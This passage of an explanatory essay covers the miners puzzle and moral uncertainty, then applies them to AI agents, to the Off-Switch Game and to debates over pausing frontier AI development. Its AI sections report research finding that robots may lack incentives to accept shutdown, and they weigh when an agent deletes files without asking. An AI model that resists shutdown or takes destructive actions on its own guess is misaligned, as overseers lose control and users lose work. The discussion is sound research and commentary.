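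These examples don't undermine most everyday reasoning. Modus ponens is safe when we know that the "if" clause is true, because there are no worlds to remove. A rescuer who learns that the miners are in A can therefore conclude that she ought to block A. Modus ponens is also safe, with a minor restriction on the "if" clause, when the truth of the conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's information. Suppose the miners have a jackhammer if they are in A and a blowtorch if they are in B. We can infer that they have a jackhammer or a blowtorch. This argument has the same form as the paradox, but which tools the miners have doesn't depend on what the rescuers know.

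Reasoning can go wrong when we suppose something we don't know and then draw a conclusion that depends on what information we have. Someone in an office with the blinds down can truly say that the streets might not be wet, and that if it is raining, they must be wet. If she supposes that it is raining, she can infer by modus ponens that the streets must be wet, which contradicts her first claim. She will then have "proved" that it isn't raining without looking outside.

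Both arguments about the mine also apply modus ponens to something we merely suppose, so the mistake could lie in how we use the supposition rather than in modus ponens. Justin Bledin takes this view in his 2015 defence of modus ponens. If a good argument is one whose conclusion holds whenever our information establishes its premises, then modus ponens is always good, and Kolodny and MacFarlane agree that it meets this standard. On Bledin's view, we go wrong when we conclude, supposing that the miners are in A, that we ought to block A, and then use this conclusion as if it held without the supposition. Avoiding this mistake means restricting reasoning by cases and proof by contradiction. Both sides deny that the rescuers can infer that they ought to block a shaft, and part of their dispute is about what to call "valid". Kolodny and MacFarlane require a valid argument to preserve truth, and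 it can be true that the miners are in A even when nobody knows it.

### Denying the conditionals

Andrić keeps all the rules of inference and rejects the two conditionals. If "ought" means what we ought to do all things considered, then rescuers who don't know where the miners are ought not to risk blocking shaft A, even if the miners are there. Andrić assumes that modus ponens is valid, and thinks this is fair because Kolodny and MacFarlane offer the miners puzzle as a reason to doubt that rule.

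We still have to explain why the conditionals sound true. Andrić suggests that we hear them as claims about what would be best, for example that if the miners are in A, our blocking A would be the best thing to happen. Such claims don't settle what anyone ought to do. A surgeon who killed one patient and used his organs to save five others might bring about the best outcome, but most people think she ought not to do it.

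This leaves the rescuers with only the weaker claim that if they know the miners are in A, they ought to block A. *What we know and what to do* (Charlow 2011) defends the original conditional with a test that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. To decide whether to accept "if P, then Q", we add P to our information and see whether Q follows. Once we add that the miners are in A, we clearly ought to block A.

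Andrić supposes that the miners are in A but that the rescuers don't know it, while under Ramsey's test we add the miners' location to the information we use. English seems to allow both readings, since "Even if the miners are in A, we ought not to block it" sounds as natural as "If the miners are in A, we ought to block it." Andrić has therefore identified a real way of understanding the conditionals, but the paradox arises if they are true on even one reading, and they seem to be true on Ramsey's.

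### Why a fixed ranking brings the paradox back

Charlow agrees that we have to give up modus ponens for indicative conditionals, but argues that doing so doesn't solve the puzzle. On Angelika Kratzer's theory, the standard one in linguistics, the context supplies a set of possible worlds and a separate ranking of them, and an "if" clause narrows the set. Modus ponens fails on this theory, but if the ranking stays fixed when the set narrows, we can still prove that the rescuers ought to block a shaft.

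In each of the best worlds given the rescuers' information, the miners are in either A or B. If they are in A in one of these worlds, that world must still be one of the best when we remove the worlds where they are in B, because we are comparing it with fewer worlds. Similarly, if the best restaurant in Manhattan is in SoHo, it must be the best restaurant in SoHo. But if "If the miners are in A, we ought to block A" is true, then we block A in all the best worlds that remain, including this one. The same reasoning applies to B. So we block a shaft in every best world, and therefore we ought to block one.

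Kolodny and MacFarlane avoid this result by letting the ranking change. Charlow complains that they say too little about why it should. He argues that what we know determines when we can treat something valuable as a reason to act. Saving all ten miners would be the best outcome, but the rescuers can't treat it as a reason to block A while they don't know where the miners are. We can treat it as a reason to block A when we suppose that the miners are there.

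Charlow also notices a difference between "should" and "must". Suppose someone says that we must block A if the miners are in A, that we must block B if they are in B, and that we may block neither. Most of the people he asked heard a conflict, though some did not, and he doesn't treat their reactions as settled data. If the majority is right, "must" doesn't depend on information in the way "should" does. Giving up modus ponens can't explain the difference, since the "if" is the same with "should" and with "must". Kolodny and MacFarlane set the difference between "ought" and "must" aside.

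Bronfman and Dowell think Kratzer's theory can handle the rescuers' verdict if we rank each world by how well the agent's act in that world can be expected to turn out. All the worlds where she does the same thing then rank equally. But to make the two conditionals true as well, the ranking has to take account of what the "if" clause adds, and Carr thinks this is inconsistent with Kratzer's theory.

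### Ranking what the rescuers can choose

Fabrizio Cariani, Magdalena Kaufmann and Stefan Kaufmann rank the options that an agent can knowingly choose. The rescuers can knowingly block A, but they can't knowingly block whichever shaft holds the miners. This explains why they needn't take the action that would save all ten.

*A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (Caso 2025) builds a similar idea into Kratzer's theory. Caso divides the possible worlds into groups according to what the agent does, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between worlds in the same group. In Cariani's earlier theory, "ought" applies to whole groups of worlds, which separates it from words like "might" and "must", but Caso has it apply to individual worlds. Unlike Kolodny and MacFarlane, Caso doesn't need claims whose truth depends on an information state as well as a world. On Caso's theory, both conditionals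 are true and modus ponens fails.

Caso illustrates the ranking with expected values, but the final definition adds up the values of only those results that an act guarantees. Leaving both shafts open guarantees nine survivors, so it scores 9, while blocking A guarantees nothing and scores 0. This gives the right answer at even odds. But the scores stay the same when the rescuers are 95 percent sure that the miners are in A, even though blocking A would then save an expected 9.5 lives. And if leaving both shafts open saved only four miners, it would still score higher, 4 to 0, although at even odds blocking either shaft would save an expected five. In these cases, the definition as written gives the same verdicts as maximin.

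The logic in *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale 2026) does use expected value. It is for agents who work out the results of their possible acts before choosing one. Each world has a number for how desirable it is, which in the mine is the number of survivors. For each act, the agent averages the numbers for the worlds that might result, and she ought to choose an act with the highest average. As before, blocking A scores 5 and blocking neither shaft scores 9. The calculation treats all the possible worlds as equally likely, so it can't directly represent a rescuer who is 95 percent sure. Cignarale plans to add probabilities.

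The logic also has a formula for what an agent ought to do under a condition. Cignarale's definition requires the condition to be true after the act, but the condition doesn't affect the averages. The claim that we ought to block A on condition that the miners are there is therefore false, since blocking A still saves an average of 5 miners. The averages change only if someone gives the agent information.

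Cignarale's hospital example illustrates this. Alice can give a patient one drug that almost always works but is useless if he has a certain allergy, or a second that works 40 percent of the time. She doesn't know whether he has the allergy, so the first drug scores 50 and the second 40. If her colleague Bethany tells her that he has it, the first drug scores 0 and the second still scores 40, so she ought to give him the second. This fits the subjectivist's weaker conditional about what we ought to do if we know where the miners are, but not the conditionals in the paradox.

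### When the "if" clause is about what we do

Kolodny and MacFarlane's theory also has a problem with conditionals about the agent's own act, such as "If we block shaft A, we ought to block shaft A." The theory evaluates the "ought" using only the worlds where we block A, so we block A in the best of those worlds. This makes the conditional automatically true, even though the fact that we block A doesn't seem to justify risking ten lives.

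Carr presses the problem with a case from decision theory. Death has predicted whether you will go to Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow, and he will be waiting in the city he predicted. He is a very reliable predictor. Many people accept that if you go to Aleppo, you ought not to go to Aleppo, because Death will be there, and likewise for Damascus. Before you have any idea which city you will choose, though, you are permitted to go to either. But if we remove every world where you don't go to Aleppo, it can't be true that you ought not to go there.

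Causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about, gives this conditional a clear meaning. Suppose that Death's predictions are 99 percent reliable and that meeting him is worth −100. Given that you will go to Aleppo, he is almost certainly there already, so the expected value of going to Aleppo is −99 and that of going to Damascus is −1. Some philosophers will reject the conditional or say that you face a dilemma. Carr replies that their reasons should concern how to act, since a theory of what "if" and "ought" mean shouldn't rule out a coherent view about what to do.

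Carr's solution is to distinguish between how information changes which acts are available and how it changes which acts are better. In one version of the proposal, the "if" clause changes only the ranking of acts, so all three options remain open when we suppose that the rescuers will block A. This supposition gives no information about where the miners are, so blocking neither shaft is still best, and it is false that if the rescuers block A, they ought to block A.

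## Cautious choices under moral uncertainty and in AI

The rescuers are unsure only about the facts, but someone who knows all the facts can still be unsure what matters. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) adapts Jackson's drug case to describe such a person.

### A doctor who is unsure about animals

Susan is a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she will live with a disability, at half the welfare of a healthy person, and Charlotte will die. If Charlotte gets it all, she will recover completely and Anne will die. If Susan splits the vial, both will live at slightly less than half their full welfare. Susan is certain that she should add up welfare. But she thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's.

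With full welfare at 100, and 49 each if Susan splits the vial, the totals are:

| Susan's choice | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully |
|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both views, so Susan can be certain it is wrong. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord still think she should do it, because either alternative risks a grave wrong. If the two views are equally likely, splitting has an expected value of 73.5 and each alternative has 50. More generally, if q is the probability that chimpanzee welfare counts fully, the expected value is 49 + 49q for splitting, 50 for giving Anne everything, and 100q for giving Charlotte everything. Splitting therefore has the highest expected value whenever q is between 1/49 and 49/51, or roughly 2 and 96 percent.

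The case has the miners' structure, and it counts against My Favorite Theory, which is MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's name for the obvious approach of following whichever moral theory you find most probable. If Susan were 51 percent sure that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, she would have to give Anne the whole vial and let Charlotte die. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible leads to the same result. Parfit called this second rule too simple, and it fails under moral uncertainty for the same reason it fails in the miners case, which is that it excludes the compromise because the compromise has no chance of being right.

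My Favorite Theory also depends on how we count theories. Suppose Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She is 60 percent confident in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 40 percent confident in a theory that forbids it, so under My Favorite Theory she should kill. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and gives each 30 percent. Her favourite theory is now the one that forbids the killing, although she is still 60 percent confident that the killing is permissible.

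Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman reply that two versions count as one theory only if you are certain that they will never disagree about what to do. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer with the example of Tracy, who is 98 percent confident that benefits to the worse off matter more. She divides that confidence equally among 98 versions of the view, which disagree only in rare cases, and puts the other 2 percent in utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Torpman's test makes utilitarianism her favourite theory, so she should follow it even where all 98 versions oppose it.

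If Susan ought to split the vial, this "ought" can't be the one that ordinary moral theories are about. Concluding that she ought to split it gives her no reason to doubt either of the two views on which splitting is wrong. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that this "ought" is either a second level of moral "ought", which takes into account her uncertainty about the first level, or a requirement of rationality on someone who cares about avoiding wrongdoing, especially serious wrongdoing.

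They strengthen the case by supposing that Susan can pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who will have thought for a long time about the value of chimpanzees. It seems clear that she should buy the letter and act on it. But whichever view is true, it would be better to do the right thing immediately and keep the $5. Anyone who thinks Susan ought to do what is in fact right can't explain why she should buy the letter.

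### Whether moral ignorance is different

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson deny that there is any such "ought". They hold that if chimpanzee welfare does count fully, Susan ought to cure Charlotte, however unsure she is. Sepielli discusses an objection from Harman about a man called Cain, whose confidence is divided entirely among evil moral theories. If what Cain ought to do depends on how probable he finds each theory, he ought to do something evil. Misleading evidence about the shafts might justify a rescuer in blocking the wrong one, but it is hard to believe that anything could justify Cain in doing evil.

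Sepielli replies that when we say how probable a moral theory is, we express our own confidence in it and don't report anyone's state of mind. We can therefore say that Cain ought not to do evil, and that he is wrong if he disagrees, because the theories that permit it are almost certainly false. This deals with Cain, but it seems to have an awkward consequence for Susan. Someone who is sure that chimpanzees count fully should say that Susan ought to give Charlotte the whole vial, just as the adviser who knows where the miners are says that the rescuer ought to block shaft A.

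Weatherson also objects that good people care about things like helping the needy and keeping promises, and that caring about rightness as such is a kind of fetishism. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that a good person cares about both those things and rightness. If she came to believe that something she does is wrong, she ought to start caring about whatever makes it wrong. They add that even a fetishist can choose more or less rationally. Still, the objection points to a real difference between the cases. Unlike the rescuers, who can explain their choice entirely by their concern for the miners, Susan can't explain hers entirely by concern for her patients, because she doesn't know how much concern one of them deserves.

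Weatherson also worries about a regress. Someone unsure about morality will probably also be unsure how to act when unsure about morality, and so on without end. Sepielli answers that at some point people stop consciously wondering and act, though they might have doubts if asked. Sepielli admits that this is only a partial answer. It leaves unclear why acting on a principle you would doubt if you thought about it is any better than a leap of faith.

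### Comparing stakes across theories

The calculation for Susan assumes that a unit of value on one view is worth the same as a unit on the other. This is plausible here, because the views agree about Anne and differ only about Charlotte. It is much less clear how to compare, say, the wrongness of breaking a promise on a Kantian theory with a loss of happiness on a utilitarian one.

In Susan's case, the comparison can be far off without changing her best choice. Suppose we multiply every value on the view that chimpanzees count fully by k. At even odds, splitting the vial remains the best choice as long as k is between 1/48 and 24.5.

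But if the theories supply only rankings, the argument for compromise no longer works. For such theories, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use a voting method, the Borda count, which gives each option a point for every option ranked below it. One view ranks Anne first, splitting second and Charlotte third, and the other reverses the order. If the two views are equally probable, all three options get the same score. If one view becomes slightly more probable, its first choice wins. Gibbard's point about ordinal scales applies here too, with moral theories in place of shafts.

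### An AI agent that can act or ask

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, often have to choose between acting on their best guess and stopping to ask. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the obsolete one of two folders, and the agent can't tell which one is obsolete. Deleting the right folder is worth 10, and deleting the wrong one is worth 0 rather than less, since there is a backup. Asking is worth 9, because it leads to the right deletion but takes some of the user's time.

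These are the same numbers as in the mine case, so asking is best until the agent is more than 90 percent sure which folder is obsolete. If there is no backup, and deleting the wrong folder has a value of −90, then the expected value of deleting is 10p − 90(1 − p), or 100p − 90, where p is the agent's confidence that it has the right folder. Asking has a value of 9, so it is now best until the agent is more than 99 percent sure.

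The same figures give the value of information, which is how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns something before choosing. Suppose each folder is equally likely to be obsolete, and the agent can read a log file without penalty to find out which one is. It could then get 10 instead of the 9 it gets by asking, so reading the log is worth 1. In the version with a backup, if the agent couldn't ask, it would have to guess, and reading the log would be worth 5. A good safe option therefore makes information less valuable. In the mine, learning where the miners are would save only one more life. But the rescuers' safe option is to do nothing, so they can keep looking until the water arrives without giving anything up.

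*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, presents a well-known model of the choice between acting and deferring. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks its act is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. Acting immediately and switching itself off both have an expected value of 0. If the human will allow the act only when it is good, waiting has an expected value of 5. The robot's uncertainty about what the human wants therefore gives it a reason not to disable its off switch.

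Unlike the safe option in the mine, waiting in this game does as well as the best alternative whether the act is good or bad. If waiting also reduces the payoff by 1, it is never best in hindsight, and the game has the same structure as the miners puzzle. Waiting then has an expected value of 4, still higher than the alternatives.

The result depends on the human's judgement as well as the robot's uncertainty. In the folder example without a backup, suppose the agent does whatever the user tells it, and the user picks the wrong folder with probability e. Asking is then worth 9 − 100e, and is better than acting only if p is less than 0.99 − e. An agent that is 95 percent sure should ask a user who is wrong 2 percent of the time, but not one who is wrong 10 percent of the time.

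Researchers later found other gaps. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a robot with a mistaken model of what humans value may have no incentive to accept shutdown. Andrew Garber and colleagues found that when the robot can see things the human can't, it may do better by avoiding shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. Sven Neth argued in 2025 that an AI agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn what people prefer.

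### Caution beyond expected value

Suppose the folders have a backup and the agent is 95 percent sure which one is obsolete. Deleting it is worth 9.5 on average and asking is worth a certain 9, so expected value favours deleting. One reason to ask anyway would be risk aversion, a preference for the certain 9 over a gamble worth slightly more on average.

Another reason would be that the agent's confidence is unreliable. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord cite research in which people who said they were 98 percent certain were wrong about 30 percent of the time. If an AI agent were that overconfident, a deletion it was 98 percent sure about would really be worth 7 with a backup and −20 without one. It should then ask in both cases, even if it is not risk-averse. This justification is easier to test because developers can measure how often an agent is right when it says it is sure.

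Developers' written guidance for their models contains both ordinary expected-value reasoning and stronger kinds of caution. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how it wants them to behave in a document it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, it asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when a model works on its own and because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. It also asks Claude to look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer. This is close to the reasoning about folders. In an earlier draft, which became public in late 2025, Anthropic also asked Claude to accept a worse expected outcome in return for lower variance (less spread in the possible results). An agent following that instruction might well ask about the folder at 95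 percent.

Microsoft's draft is stricter. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that it aims to keep humans in meaningful control and should guide the company's models from 2027. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 article in THE Journal, it ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft has no threshold like the rescuers' 90 percent, so a model should not break a rule however sure it is that doing so would help. Distrust of the model's judgement could justify this, because a model with bad aims or bad judgement might be just as sure.

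### Whether delay is a safe option

Some AI companies now face a choice about caution on a much larger scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

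Delaying the next AI model can look like leaving both shafts open, though Amodei doesn't mention the miners. People would lose a few weeks of benefits if the model would have been safe, but the delay might prevent a disaster if it would have been dangerous. The comparison works only if a delay turns out nearly as well as the best alternative in either case, and people who study AI disagree about whether it does.

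Some of the disagreement is about how much a delay achieves. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's plans. In its model, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, largely because research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring waits of 60 to 90 days, which might delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three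 and a half to five months.

These estimates measure how much later dangerous AI would arrive, but Amodei wants the delay mainly for what Anthropic can do with the time. In the earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explained that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, and compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Amodei thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the folders example, delay is valuable because the agent can read the log in the meantime, and without a log the agent would face the same gamble later.

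The other disagreement is about what rivals will do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to co-operate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both co-operated. The miners stay where they are whatever the rescuers decide, but AI companies and governments respond to one another. Regan's original example also involved uncertainty about another agent's choice, but a company that stops on its own has no equivalent of Whiff's "override".

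RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), uses rough numbers to argue that stopping alone can be a bad bet for an AI company. In the example, things have an 80 percent chance of going well if the company builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if a rival does.

To extend the example, suppose the chance of a good result would be 95 percent if everyone stopped. Stopping is then better than continuing only if there is more than about a 57 percent chance that the others will stop too. But suppose the company could start again if the others refused, having lost only a little ground, so that its chance of a good result was 75 percent instead of 60. Stopping would then break even at a 25 percent chance of agreement. Whether a pause is a reasonable bet therefore depends heavily on whether the company can reverse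 it in time.

Similar questions arise between countries. Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects even to slowing down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei mostly asserts, rather than demonstrates, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how it would turn into military domination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, but calls even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate".

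Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says the hard questions are whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice, especially internationally, but warns against ruling out extraordinary efforts once AI starts to transform the world.

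Amodei holds that the risk from AI depends on how carefully people build it, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. On this view, AI also differs from the mine, where the rescuers can take the odds as given and choose among three acts. An AI company's choice changes the odds through its own safety work and its effect on competitors, so no one can settle the matter by estimating a single probability and comparing it with a threshold.

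How closely a short delay resembles leaving both shafts open depends mostly on how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If Lifland is right, a six-week delay would leave most of the danger in place, unlike leaving both shafts open.
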